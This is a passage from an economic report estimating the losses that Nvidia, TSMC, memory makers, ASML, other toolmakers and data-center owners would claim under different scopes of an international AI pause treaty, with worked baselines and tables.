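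Nvidia has also committed to buy much more than it holds. Its commitments to suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion by October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before it places firm orders, though possibly at a cost. A cancellation fee only moves a loss from the supplier to Nvidia, so the $390 billion should never be added to a claim in full.

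Anyone assessing a claim today would also have to wait for better accounts. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia missed the December deadline for its full quarterly filing after finding material weaknesses in its financial controls. The company blamed senior managers for failing to report relationships and set the right tone, and it warned investors not to rely on its past assurances about those controls. The board's investigation also covers possible breaches of export rules. If some past sales turn out to have been illegal, a tribunal would have good reason to exclude them from the baseline.

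### Rivals and the foundry

Other chip designers would lose less profit than their share of computing power implies. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarizes data from the research group Epoch AI, attributes over 60% of the computing power of AI chips to Nvidia, and most of the rest to Google and Amazon. If every rival earned as much per unit of computing power as Nvidia, together they would lose at most another $215 billion of profit in a complete stop. The actual loss would be far smaller, because Google and Amazon use most of their chips in their own data centers and don't earn a seller's margin on those chips.

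If the supply of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips stopped, the two companies would be hurt as data-center owners. Their loss would be the income the new chips could have earned, minus the cost of making and running them. Counting lost chip sales as well would compensate them twice for the same loss.

Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into finished chips, does have a seller's claim. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, and that their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. But Broadcom's loss is only its own margin on TPUs, which it would have to separate from the rest of its business. Its baseline would also be hard to establish when shipments can grow that much in one quarter.

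AMD sells accelerators much as Nvidia does, so its loss can be calculated the same way, as lost accelerator sales minus avoided production costs. Google and Amazon account for most of the computing power that Nvidia doesn't supply, so AMD, Huawei and the remaining suppliers must together account for less than 20% of the total. Even if they were as profitable as Nvidia, their combined loss would be less than about $107 billion.

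Huawei's claim would depend mostly on sales in China. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, including chips that China makes itself. Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no sales of data-center processors to China, so Huawei could claim lost sales there without overlapping with Nvidia's forecast. Elsewhere, rivals' baselines could easily overlap. If Nvidia and AMD each expected to win the same $20 billion order, a fund that accepted both forecasts would pay for profits on $40 billion of sales. An independent estimate of the whole market would help catch such double counting, and Epoch AI maintains one built from company reports and analyst coverage (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*).

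TSMC's revenue from Nvidia is limited by Nvidia's production costs, which were about $29 billion in the October quarter, or $117 billion a year. Those costs also include memory, packaging, assembly and warranties. A foundry saves little by standing idle, because it has already bought its machines and would want to keep its trained staff. If TSMC received half of Nvidia's production costs, about $58 billion, and idling saved it only a third of that amount, it would lose about $39 billion a year. Both fractions are assumptions, and lost sales of chips for other designers would add to the total. TSMC could reduce the loss by selling the capacity to makers of phone and computer chips, but only if those customers wanted more than they were already getting.

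### Where the profits are

Most of the money at stake belongs to American companies, since Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Google and Amazon are all based in the United States. Nvidia's income tax expense was $11.8 billion in the July quarter, or about $47 billion a year at that rate. Most of that presumably goes to the US Treasury, although Nvidia reports that some of its income is taxed at lower rates in other countries. The $322 billion figure is before tax, so it already includes the lost tax.

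If the American government agreed to a production halt, it would therefore impose most of the accelerator losses on its own companies and budget. Whether to compensate Nvidia would mainly be a domestic question. Other countries would have little reason to help pay for compensation, particularly if the United States had written the treaty.

Compensating Taiwan would be more difficult. Taiwan hosts TSMC's most advanced factories and would bear much of the foundry loss, but it is not a member of the United Nations, and China, which would probably be a founding party to any pause, claims it as its own territory. A treaty fund that pays only member governments might have no accepted way to pay Taiwan's government. Paying TSMC directly would avoid the question of Taiwan's status but would not cover the government's own losses.

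### What sales would have been

The $322 billion assumes that sales would have stayed at the level of the latest quarter, but Nvidia expects much more. On December 1, 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, reaffirmed that revenue should grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which starts at the end of January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). Nvidia's sales in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 were $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion. With a forecast of $130 billion for the fourth, the total for fiscal 2027 is about $424 billion. If the pause coincided with fiscal 2028, growth of 75% would put Nvidia's expected sales for that year at $741 billion, with roughly $690 billion from data centers.

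Nvidia could defend that forecast fairly well. It made the forecast before anyone asked for compensation, and Kress says demand still exceeds supply. Revenue in the July quarter also beat outside analysts' average expectation by 4.2%, according to S&P Global (2026).

The supply commitments also strongly suggest that Nvidia did not expect a slump, since they grew nearly eightfold in a year. They stood at about $50 billion in October 2025, $95 billion in January 2026 according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, and $390 billion in October 2026. But these are Nvidia's promises to buy parts, not orders from customers. At the gross margin of 71% to 72% that Nvidia forecasts for the next quarter, $741 billion of sales would cost about $211 billion to produce. In July, only $87 billion of the commitments fell in fiscal 2028. The later increase may have closed much of that gap, but the total is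 spread over several years.

The $130 billion forecast for the coming quarter also overstates growth, because that quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Over 13 weeks, it is equivalent to about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the previous quarter. To reach $741 billion, Nvidia would have to average $185 billion a quarter throughout fiscal 2028. That is possible for a company that has just doubled its sales, but a government asked to pay compensation based on that figure would want to see customers' signed orders.

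Another possible baseline is the trend for the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release set off a rush for chips, so a claimant who included that year would get a steeper trend. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

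Growth in computing power sold is also a poor proxy for growth in dollar sales, because each generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. Nvidia's data-center sales grew 2.1-fold over the past year. If the computing power sold grew 2.5-fold, a dollar bought about 19% more than it had a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the sales figure covers only Nvidia, while the computing power figure covers the whole market. A claimant who applied the 2.5-fold trend to dollar sales would overstate a single year's baseline by about $158 billion.

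The table shows what Nvidia would lose if all its data-center sales stopped during fiscal 2028, with the gross margin held at 74.8% in every row.

| Baseline | Data-center sales | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of fiscal 2026, the last full year | $194 billion | $145 billion |
| Downturn: half the latest quarter's rate | $215 billion | $161 billion |
| Flat: the latest quarter's rate | $430 billion | $322 billion |
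| Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth | $690 billion | $516 billion |
| Trend: another 2.1-fold increase | $827 billion | $619 billion |

These figures are calculations rather than published estimates. The first row starts from Nvidia's reported total revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026 and assumes that about 90% of it came from data centers. The downturn is hypothetical, and a bursting bubble could cause a worse one. If the gross margin fell to the 71% to 72% that Nvidia expects next quarter, every figure in the last column would be about 4% lower.

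The highest claim is more than four times the lowest, although the treaty, the company and the length of the pause are the same in each row. A tribunal that insisted on past performance might choose the first row, but that seems too harsh, since Nvidia now earns more than that year's entire revenue in two quarters. Using the trend goes too far the other way, because the payer would be insuring Nvidia against any slowdown. Flat sales would be a reasonable compromise for a negotiated fund, because everyone can check them and they need no forecast, though they would probably still be somewhat unfair to Nvidia.

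### How much each scope would stop

Under a training-only pause, Nvidia loses a sale only if a customer wanted the chip for training and no other customer buys it. Excess demand makes lost sales less likely. Suppose Nvidia can deliver 100 chips and customers want 120, including 30 for training. If all 30 training orders disappear, customers still want 90, so sales fall by 10%. On the flat baseline, that would cost Nvidia $32 billion of profit. If customers had wanted only 100 chips to begin with, the same cancellations would reduce sales by 30% and cost $97 billion.

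The number of chips ordered for training is uncertain, and the share of existing chips used for training may be a misleading guide to it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Frontier developers may therefore account for a larger share of new orders than of installed chips. Purchases by Nvidia's other customers are also growing quickly. In the October quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products, while other cloud companies, industry and enterprises bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

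Even a company that wanted chips only for training would have reason not to cancel its order, because a chip that arrived ten months into the pause would miss only two months of training and then have years of use ahead of it. A fall in investment may be a greater danger to Nvidia. Developers pay for much of their computing capacity with investors' money, and investors might provide less of it in a year without better models. Orders for inference chips could then fall as well. But *Methanex* suggests that a supplier would struggle to get compensation for losses that arise because its customers buy less.

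A compute cap would remove most of that uncertainty, because chips could be sold only as replacements, and few would be needed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than 60% of it is less than a year old, and few of those chips will wear out soon. If replacements came to a tenth of Nvidia's current sales, they would bring in $43 billion of revenue and $32 billion of profit. Nvidia's loss would then be $290 billion against the flat baseline and $484 billion against its own forecast. The tenth is a guess, but only a large error in it would change these losses much.

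Replacement sales depend on the chips that exist today, so they would be about the same whichever baseline the parties chose. They would depend more on how the treaty measured capacity. If the cap counted chips, an owner could replace an old one with a new one several times as powerful, and many owners would do so at once. That would increase Nvidia's sales, but the cap would not hold computing power steady. If the cap counted computing power, the main reason to replace a working chip early would be to save electricity. Allowing "modest expansion", as the MIRI draft does, would reduce the claim further, by about $32 billion for each additional tenth of current sales permitted.

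A production halt would cost Nvidia the full amounts in the table unless it could sell its existing inventory. At current margins, finishing and shipping all $31.6 billion of inventory would bring in about $125 billion of sales, reducing Nvidia's loss by $94 billion. A real halt would probably allow much less, because the inventory includes parts and half-made products, and finishing them might count as making new chips. The rule on whether Nvidia may assemble processors that a foundry has already made could therefore change its loss by tens of billions of dollars.

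### Delayed orders and lost orders

These figures include only losses during the pause. Buyers would place some of the missing orders afterward, which would reduce the final claim. On the flat baseline, with a 10% discount rate, a $322 billion loss falls to about $176 billion if half the profit arrives a year late, and to $29 billion if all of it does.

Full recovery is unlikely even if every customer returns. If a dollar buys 19% more computing power after a year, a customer who still wants the same amount needs to spend about 16% less. If all customers did this, Nvidia would end up about $76 billion worse off, rather than $29 billion. But customers might spend the savings on more chips, since in recent years they have bought all the computing power they could get.

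Supply is the bigger obstacle to recovering lost sales, especially after a production halt, because the factories were already failing to meet demand before the pause. If they could produce an extra 20% of a normal year's output in each of the two years after the pause, Nvidia would recover 40% of its missing sales, and its loss would be about $210 billion. During a training-only pause, the factories would keep running, so any chips that customers postponed buying could be stored. A compute cap could also allow this, but a government worried about cheating would not want millions of unused accelerators in storage, and the MIRI draft gives its Executive Council the power to prevent such stockpiling.

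The loss could also be larger than a single year's profit. Suppose that Nvidia would have earned $100 billion, $150 billion and $200 billion in three successive years, but a pause delayed these profits by a year, so that it earned nothing, $100 billion and $150 billion instead. Nvidia would have lost $200 billion by the end of the third year, before discounting, even though demand had not permanently fallen. This could happen if the pause also delayed the factories and power stations needed for future growth. Nvidia would have a reasonable economic argument for including the later years, but it would be claiming profits on chips it had not yet designed, for data centers nobody had started to build. A fund could avoid this dispute by paying a first installment for the pause year and settling the rest once actual sales show how many orders came back.

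## Lost sales of high-bandwidth memory and lithography tools

A memory maker that loses its HBM orders can use most of the same factory to make ordinary memory, which is scarce and extremely profitable in late 2026. ASML has no similar alternative because only chipmakers can use its lithography tools, and they buy them mainly to expand. Accelerator prices already include the cost of the memory and, indirectly, of the tools, so to avoid double counting, only the profits calculated here should be added to Nvidia's.

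### Why HBM uses so much factory capacity

HBM and ordinary memory are both kinds of DRAM, the working memory a computer uses while it runs. Companies make HBM by stacking layers of DRAM vertically, which increases performance and reduces power use (S&P Global, 2026). They thin the chips, connect them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and bond them to a base chip that exchanges data with the accelerator.

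Factories print chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and can process only a limited number each month. In a separate note, S&P Global (2026) estimates that one bit of HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity of one bit of ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is rising. HBM needs more because its chips require extra area for the vertical wires, and one faulty layer can ruin a stack of good ones. The ratio will probably keep rising, because Samsung expects the chips in the next two generations of HBM to be larger and to need more wiring steps (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*).

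A factory that stops making HBM can therefore produce a lot of ordinary memory. Suppose that 20 of every 100 DRAM wafers go to HBM. At a ratio of three to one, those 20 wafers yield 20 units of memory, while the other 80 yield 240. If the makers switched all 20 to ordinary memory, they would give up 20 units of HBM and gain 60 units of ordinary memory, increasing its supply by a quarter. (The 20 is an illustration, not an estimate of the real share.)

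### What the three makers earn

*SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's operating profit was more than seven times that of a year earlier. Samsung's chip division earned even more, according to *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026). Micron's revenue was 4.8 times that of a year earlier, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026), though its quarter ended a month before the other two companies' quarter.

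| Company | Quarterly revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (chip division) | $110 billion | $80 billion | 72% |
| SK Hynix | $79 billion | $63 billion | 80% |
| Micron | $54 billion | $44 billion | 81% |

At that rate, the three companies would sell about $950 billion of memory in a year, excluding Samsung's other chips. HBM is a small part of this. According to S&P Global, analysts in March 2026 expected Micron to sell $13.2 billion of HBM in its 2026 fiscal year. That is about 10% of the $133.2 billion in total revenue Micron earned that year.

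A baseline for the whole HBM market has to start from a December 2025 forecast by Micron, which expected growth of about 40% a year through 2028 from around $35 billion in 2025, according to a call transcript on moomoo. At that rate, the market would reach about $70 billion in 2027. That now looks low, because Micron has since signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices. The high baseline used here is therefore twice as large, at $140 billion.

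This range seems reasonable given Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia bought 60% of all HBM, roughly its share of AI computing power, HBM would make up 36% of its production costs with flat sales and the low baseline. The share would be 40% with Nvidia's own growth forecast and the high baseline.

Makers of high-bandwidth memory could prove their lost sales more easily than most claimants. Samsung has already sold its entire 2027 supply at its target prices, and Kwon (권) reports that customers keep asking for more. Samsung could show a tribunal signed contracts and a long record of dealings.

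### How far production can return to ordinary memory

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM with similar processes, on the same kinds of machines, and already have designs for both. During a pause, they could keep using the expensive part of the factory to make ordinary DRAM. They could not use the equipment that thins, stacks and bonds HBM, which is only part of the investment, or turn half-finished HBM wafers into laptop memory.

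A new DRAM wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so a company that switched from HBM to ordinary DRAM on the first day of a pause would have a gap in sales of about that length. Testing, retooling and finding buyers could extend the gap to six months. With some warning, the company could avoid most of it by starting ordinary DRAM wafers before the pause. It might then have another gap when the pause ended, unless the treaty allowed it to restart HBM production a few months early.

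Current prices favor switching production from HBM to ordinary DRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* gives operating margins of 88% for memory in phones and personal computers, 85% for the core data-center unit, and 79% for cars and embedded devices. The cloud unit, which includes HBM, had the lowest margin, at 76%. For every dollar of cost, the cloud unit earned about $3.20 of profit and the consumer unit about $7.30. The cloud unit also sells other memory, so its margin isn't a direct measure of HBM's, but Micron expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow HBM's profitability gap with ordinary DRAM.

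HBM became less profitable than ordinary memory partly because Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM by December 2025, before much of the rise in ordinary memory prices. At today's prices, a company forced to make ordinary memory instead of HBM could easily earn a higher profit and have no claim to compensation.

Memory makers should also find buyers easily at first. Samsung's long-term customers now include makers of phones, cars and network equipment as well as data-center companies, and it lacks the spare capacity to meet all their requests for more memory. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028, while SK Hynix expects it to last until 2030.

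But these forecasts assume that AI companies keep building data centers. A compute cap or a production halt would reduce demand for the ordinary memory and storage in AI servers just as production lines converted from HBM began adding to the supply. Memory prices could then fall as fast as they rose in the recent boom, when SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year. Most of that increase must have come from prices, because no memory maker can quadruple its output that quickly.

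### Long-term contracts

If demand collapsed, some of the loss would fall on customers. Micron has signed 16 agreements that run from 2026 to 2030, with fixed volumes and rigid pricing terms, according to Fortune (2026). They are take-or-pay contracts, so a customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory. Four of the customers are hyperscalers.

SK Hynix's agreements are more flexible. Prices follow the market within an agreed range (杨, 2026, *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*). The contracts usually last five years and together cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. In a slump, the bottom of the price range would limit SK Hynix's losses on those sales.

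A hyperscaler might have agreed to buy $10 billion of memory for servers that a compute cap forbids it to install. If the contract holds, the memory maker loses nothing, but the hyperscaler loses $4 billion if it resells the memory for $6 billion. If a court decides that the treaty counts as *force majeure* and suspends the contract, the memory maker has to find another buyer and bears the same loss. A compensation fund should pay only the company that bears the loss, but it may not know which one that is until the court rules.

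### The loss on HBM

The estimates below are this report's own calculations rather than published figures. At Micron's cloud margin, costs are about 24% of sales, and the calculation assumes that idling a production line saves half of those costs. A company that did nothing in response would therefore lose profit equal to 88% of its lost HBM sales. In a complete stop, that loss would be between $62 billion and $123 billion a year across the industry.

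The low case uses the $70 billion baseline and assumes that the makers lose three months of sales, then earn as much from ordinary memory as they would have from HBM. The high case uses the $140 billion baseline and assumes that they lose six months of sales, then earn only half as much profit from ordinary memory as they would have from HBM. Under a compute cap, replacement accelerators sustain $7 billion of HBM sales in both cases, in line with the share assumed for Nvidia.

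| Scope | Low annual loss of HBM profit | High annual loss of HBM profit |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only pause | None | $18 billion |
| Pause with a compute cap | $14 billion | $88 billion |
| Pause with a production halt | $15 billion | $92 billion |

The high case for a training-only pause assumes that 30% of HBM orders disappear and that manufacturers take six months to switch to ordinary memory, which they then sell at full price because companies are still building data centers for inference. No loss seems more likely, because 2027 supply is sold out and customers are asking for more.

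Switching to ordinary memory reduces the loss by about three quarters in the low case but by only a quarter in the high case. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of ordinary memory during the pause, which the makers would not know when they decided whether to switch. A company that switched in good faith and then sold into a falling market should still be able to claim compensation.

The table leaves out a potentially much larger loss on memory that no draft treaty restricts. The three companies sell more than $800 billion a year of memory other than HBM. If its price fell by 10%, they would lose about $85 billion, almost as much as the high-case loss on HBM. If their operating profits returned to last year's level, they would lose about $660 billion a year, twice the loss of Nvidia's data-center profit assuming flat sales. Profits are unlikely to fall that far in twelve months while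 the long-term contracts hold.

There are good reasons to leave this loss out of a claim. Companies that buy memory would gain almost exactly what the makers lost, so the world would be little worse off. Samsung would be on both sides, because its phone, television and appliance division would benefit from cheaper memory. *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026) reports that this division made an operating loss of 800 billion won last quarter. The legal case is also weak, since a maker of phone memory would be claiming for the indirect effect of a rule about AI chips. The claim in *Methanex* failed even though the connection between the measure and the loss was more direct.

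### ASML's sales and orders

ASML sold €11.7 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 57.5% and net income of €4.96 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). It expects full-year sales of €44 billion to €45 billion and a gross margin of about 56%.

Servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own brought in €3.29 billion, or 28% of the total. 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) reports that ASML expects this income to rise by about 50% this year and sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools to rise by more than 45%.

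That leaves about €32 billion a year for new machines. EUV tools accounted for 66% of machine sales in the first quarter, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. If they make up between half and two thirds of machine sales over the full year, at an assumed average price of €250 million each, ASML sells about 65 to 85 a year. The newest models cost considerably more.

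ASML's customers currently forecast more demand for 2027 and 2028 than the company plans to meet, and some have expressed interest in machines for 2029 and 2030. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, ASML had planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, and is now looking for ways to increase it further. Nordqvist cautions that expressions of interest are not sales, and that customers can still change their forecasts before ASML delivers anything.

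Forecasts can change a lot in a year. In October 2025, ASML (2025) reported quarterly sales of €7.5 billion and new orders of €5.4 billion, and said only that it did not expect sales in 2026 to be lower than in 2025. A year later, quarterly sales were 55% higher. If a pause had begun at the end of 2025, a tribunal relying on ASML's cautious forecast would have badly underestimated the company's loss. A claim made today could instead overestimate the loss.

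### Why tool orders fall so sharply

A chipmaker needs new tools to replace worn-out ones and to expand. For example, a chipmaker with 100 tools might replace 5% of them each year and expand by 20%.

| Planned growth in capacity | Tools for growth | Tools for replacement | Total order | Change in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 5 | 25 | none |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 15 | −40% |
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 | −80% |

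In the last row, the factory is producing and selling as much as before, yet the toolmaker has lost four fifths of its orders. If the chipmaker wanted to shrink by 5%, it would order nothing. AI can have this effect without accounting for most of the world's chip production, as long as it accounts for most of the growth.

The effect on tool sales would also arrive late, because chipmakers order tools long before they can sell chips made with them. ASML has to build each machine, and the chipmaker has to install it and get the rest of the factory ready. When a pause began, many machines would be nearly finished or on their way to customers, who would probably accept most of them and cut their orders for the following year. A fund that stopped counting losses on the last day of the pause might conclude that ASML had lost little, even though its deliveries were about to fall sharply.

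The known end date should prevent many of those cancellations. A machine ordered during a one-year pause might not start work until after the pause ends, so a chipmaker that cancels gives up its place in a long queue for little benefit. Some chipmakers would still cancel or delay orders. SK Hynix plans to invest far more in 2027 than in 2026, but 杨 reports that the company will adjust the amount and timing to customer demand. Samsung plans to spend 76.8 trillion won, or about $57 billion, on its chip business this year. A delay by either company would affect many toolmakers at once.

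Memory makers that convert their HBM lines to ordinary memory would reduce their own losses but increase ASML's. The converted lines would add so much ordinary capacity that the makers would no longer need to buy tools to expand it. The fund would then pay the memory makers less, but it might have to pay ASML more.

### The loss on lithography tools

The share of ASML's orders that depends on AI is uncertain. In the first quarter of 2026, 51% of its machine sales were for memory chips and 49% for logic chips, which do calculations, but both groups include chips for phones and ordinary computers. Sales growth gives another estimate. The increase in ASML's quarterly sales over the past year equals 36% of its latest quarterly total, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributes customers' rising forecasts mainly to AI. The low case therefore assumes that a pause would eliminate 36%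 of machine sales, starting from 2026 sales of €44.5 billion.

The high case starts from sales 30% higher, in line with the planned increase in capacity, and applies the example above. Under a compute cap, machine sales fall by 80%. Under a production halt they stop, because tools that had been making AI chips could make other chips, and nobody would need to buy more. The high case also assumes that ASML loses half of its service and upgrade income under either scope, because idle machines need less maintenance and a factory with spare capacity has little use for upgrades that increase output.

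| Scope | Low annual loss of ASML's profit | High annual loss of ASML's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only pause | None | €9 billion |
| Pause with a compute cap | €7 billion | €24 billion |
| Pause with a production halt | €7 billion | €28 billion |

All these figures use a gross margin of 57% and assume that ASML avoids its production costs but keeps its research and office staff. It would probably also keep many of its assembly workers because they would be hard to replace, and keeping them would increase the loss. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, the largest figure is about $32 billion, a tenth of what Nvidia would lose if its sales stayed flat.

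For a training-only pause, the high figure is based on accelerator sales falling by 30% and AI chips using a third of the world's chipmaking capacity. The fall in sales would then free a tenth of the world's capacity, halve the expansion chipmakers needed, and reduce tool orders by 40%. ASML already can't meet demand, so other customers might well buy any machines that became available. Even if they didn't, compensation would be unlikely because the treaty would not have restricted the tools or the chips made with them.

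ASML would have a stronger claim if the Executive Council in the MIRI draft refused to let it ship a finished machine. It could then point to a specific order, an agreed price and the decision that blocked the sale.

ASML could recover much of its losses after the pause, particularly if it kept building machines and stored them. If customers made all their postponed purchases a year late, the €24 billion loss under a compute cap would shrink to about €2 billion at a 10% discount rate. But ASML would have to pay for tens of billions of euros' worth of unsold machines in the meantime, and trust that the pause would end on time. If it stopped building machines, it would have little spare capacity to catch up, because it already expects to fall short of demand in 2028.

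### Other toolmakers and their suppliers

Other toolmakers would lose orders when factories stopped expanding. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make machines that deposit and etch materials on wafers or inspect the results. In Japan, Tokyo Electron makes coating and etching machines, Advantest makes chip testers, and Disco makes the grinders that thin wafers. Disco probably depends more on HBM than the others do, because ordinary memory does not need such thin chips. A memory maker that switches from HBM to ordinary memory can keep using its etching machines but has little reason to buy more grinders.

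Together these companies could lose more than ASML. If lithography accounts for about a quarter of spending on chipmaking tools, the rest of the industry sells roughly three times as much. If its margins and fall in orders were similar to ASML's, its losses could reach €85 billion in the high case for a production halt. This estimate is very rough because some of these companies depend much less on AI than others, but leaving the group out would make the total for toolmakers far too low.

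Germany's largest losses would be among ASML's suppliers. Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines, and Trumpf makes the lasers that help produce their light. ASML's payments to both are production costs it would avoid in a pause, so Germany could add the two suppliers' lost profits to the total without double counting.

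## Data centers already built or under contract

Data-center owners have already spent much of the money that a pause would put at risk. Unlike toolmakers, who would lose future sales, owners have already paid for chips and buildings and may still owe lenders for both. They would keep this property during a pause, and most could still earn income from it, so their losses would be smaller than their total spending. A claim for the full amount would be the largest in the supply chain.

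### What a campus costs

The industry measures a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw. A 1-gigawatt campus uses about as much electricity as 850,000 American homes and costs about $41 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The paper also breaks down the cost of a 200-megawatt campus, a fifth of that size.

| Part | 200 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |
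|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Data-center facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| **Total** | **$8.2 billion** | **$41 billion** |

The grid connection is the cheapest part of a data center and probably holds its value best. Power is scarce and many companies are waiting to be connected, so an owner who gave up on AI entirely could still find a buyer for the connection. The building is more specialized. A rack of AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for an older rack, so the owner has paid for liquid cooling and heavy electrical equipment that an ordinary tenant would not need.

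The computing equipment makes up two thirds of the cost and has few uses outside AI, but operators can switch it from training to inference. Location may limit how well this works. Van Nieuwerburgh notes in an earlier draft, from March 2026, that training can happen far from users, while inference often needs to be near cities to respond quickly. A remote training campus might earn less from chatbots, though it could still handle long jobs that don't need a quick response.

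### How long AI chips last

Companies depreciate an asset by spreading its cost over its expected life. The length of that life greatly affects the depreciation they record on the $28 billion of equipment in a 1-gigawatt campus.

| Assumed life | Yearly depreciation | Value left after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $4.7 billion | $14 billion |
| Five years | $5.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
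| Four years | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Three years | $9.3 billion | None |

Hyperscalers depreciate their servers over five to six years. The investment firm Research Affiliates argues in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* that this is too long. Old chips rarely break, but Nvidia launches better ones every year, and an old chip's rent eventually stops covering its costs. The hourly rent for an H100 fell from a peak near $8 in 2024 to below $3 by late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. The investor Michael Burry estimated that hyperscalers' assumptions would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Weiss Ratings' *AI's Buildout Has a Collateral Problem*. Burry was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time, so he stood to gain if others agreed.

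The fall in rents is weaker evidence of a short useful life than it appears. An H100 rented continuously at $1 an hour brings in $8,760 a year. If electricity costs $1,000 a year, the owner is better off running the chip than shutting it down, even though that rent would not justify buying a new one for $30,000. The $8 peak was also caused by a shortage, so part of the later fall came from the shortage ending and not from the chips aging. Short-term rents are also weak evidence about chips on long contracts.

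For a compensation fund, the dispute is a reason not to rely on book values. An owner with a six-year schedule could claim $14 billion for chips that a more cautious owner had already written down to nothing. Rents just before the pause would be a fairer guide, since they show what customers actually pay for chips of that age. (Buildings and power equipment last much longer. The example further down assumes 30 years.)

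### Finished sites, unfinished sites and signed contracts

The four largest spenders plan $720 billion to $740 billion in capital expenditure for 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Company | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

The companies had spent over $515 billion of this by the end of September. If a pause began in January 2027, they would already have spent the whole amount, but most of their 2027 budgets would be unspent. Some of the money went to things other than AI.

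Developers have spent less on unfinished sites than the final price suggests. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), notes that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A 1-gigawatt campus complete except for its computing equipment has cost about $13 billion, less than a third of its final cost. The United States had about 36 gigawatts of data centers under construction in early 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, though not all of that was for AI.

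Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have signed commitments for more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have not started, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The companies report these figures differently, and some of the money, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's content deals, is not for data centers.

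A one-year pause would affect only a small part of these commitments. Some of the leases run for 30 years. If the average is 15 years, which is only a guess, one year's rent on the $1.3 trillion in leases would be about $87 billion. Many of the other commitments will become capex when the goods arrive, so adding the $3 trillion to future capex plans would count them twice.

### Anthropic's four totals

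Model developers have also made large commitments. The biggest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026), so they rent most of it. Anthropic published its prospectus for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and press reports on the prospectus and its later amendments give very different totals for the company's commitments.

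| Total | What it appears to include |
|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus leases of computing chips |
| About $800 billion | The same $475 billion, plus $321.4 billion of leases signed by June 30 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the amended filing of November 10 |

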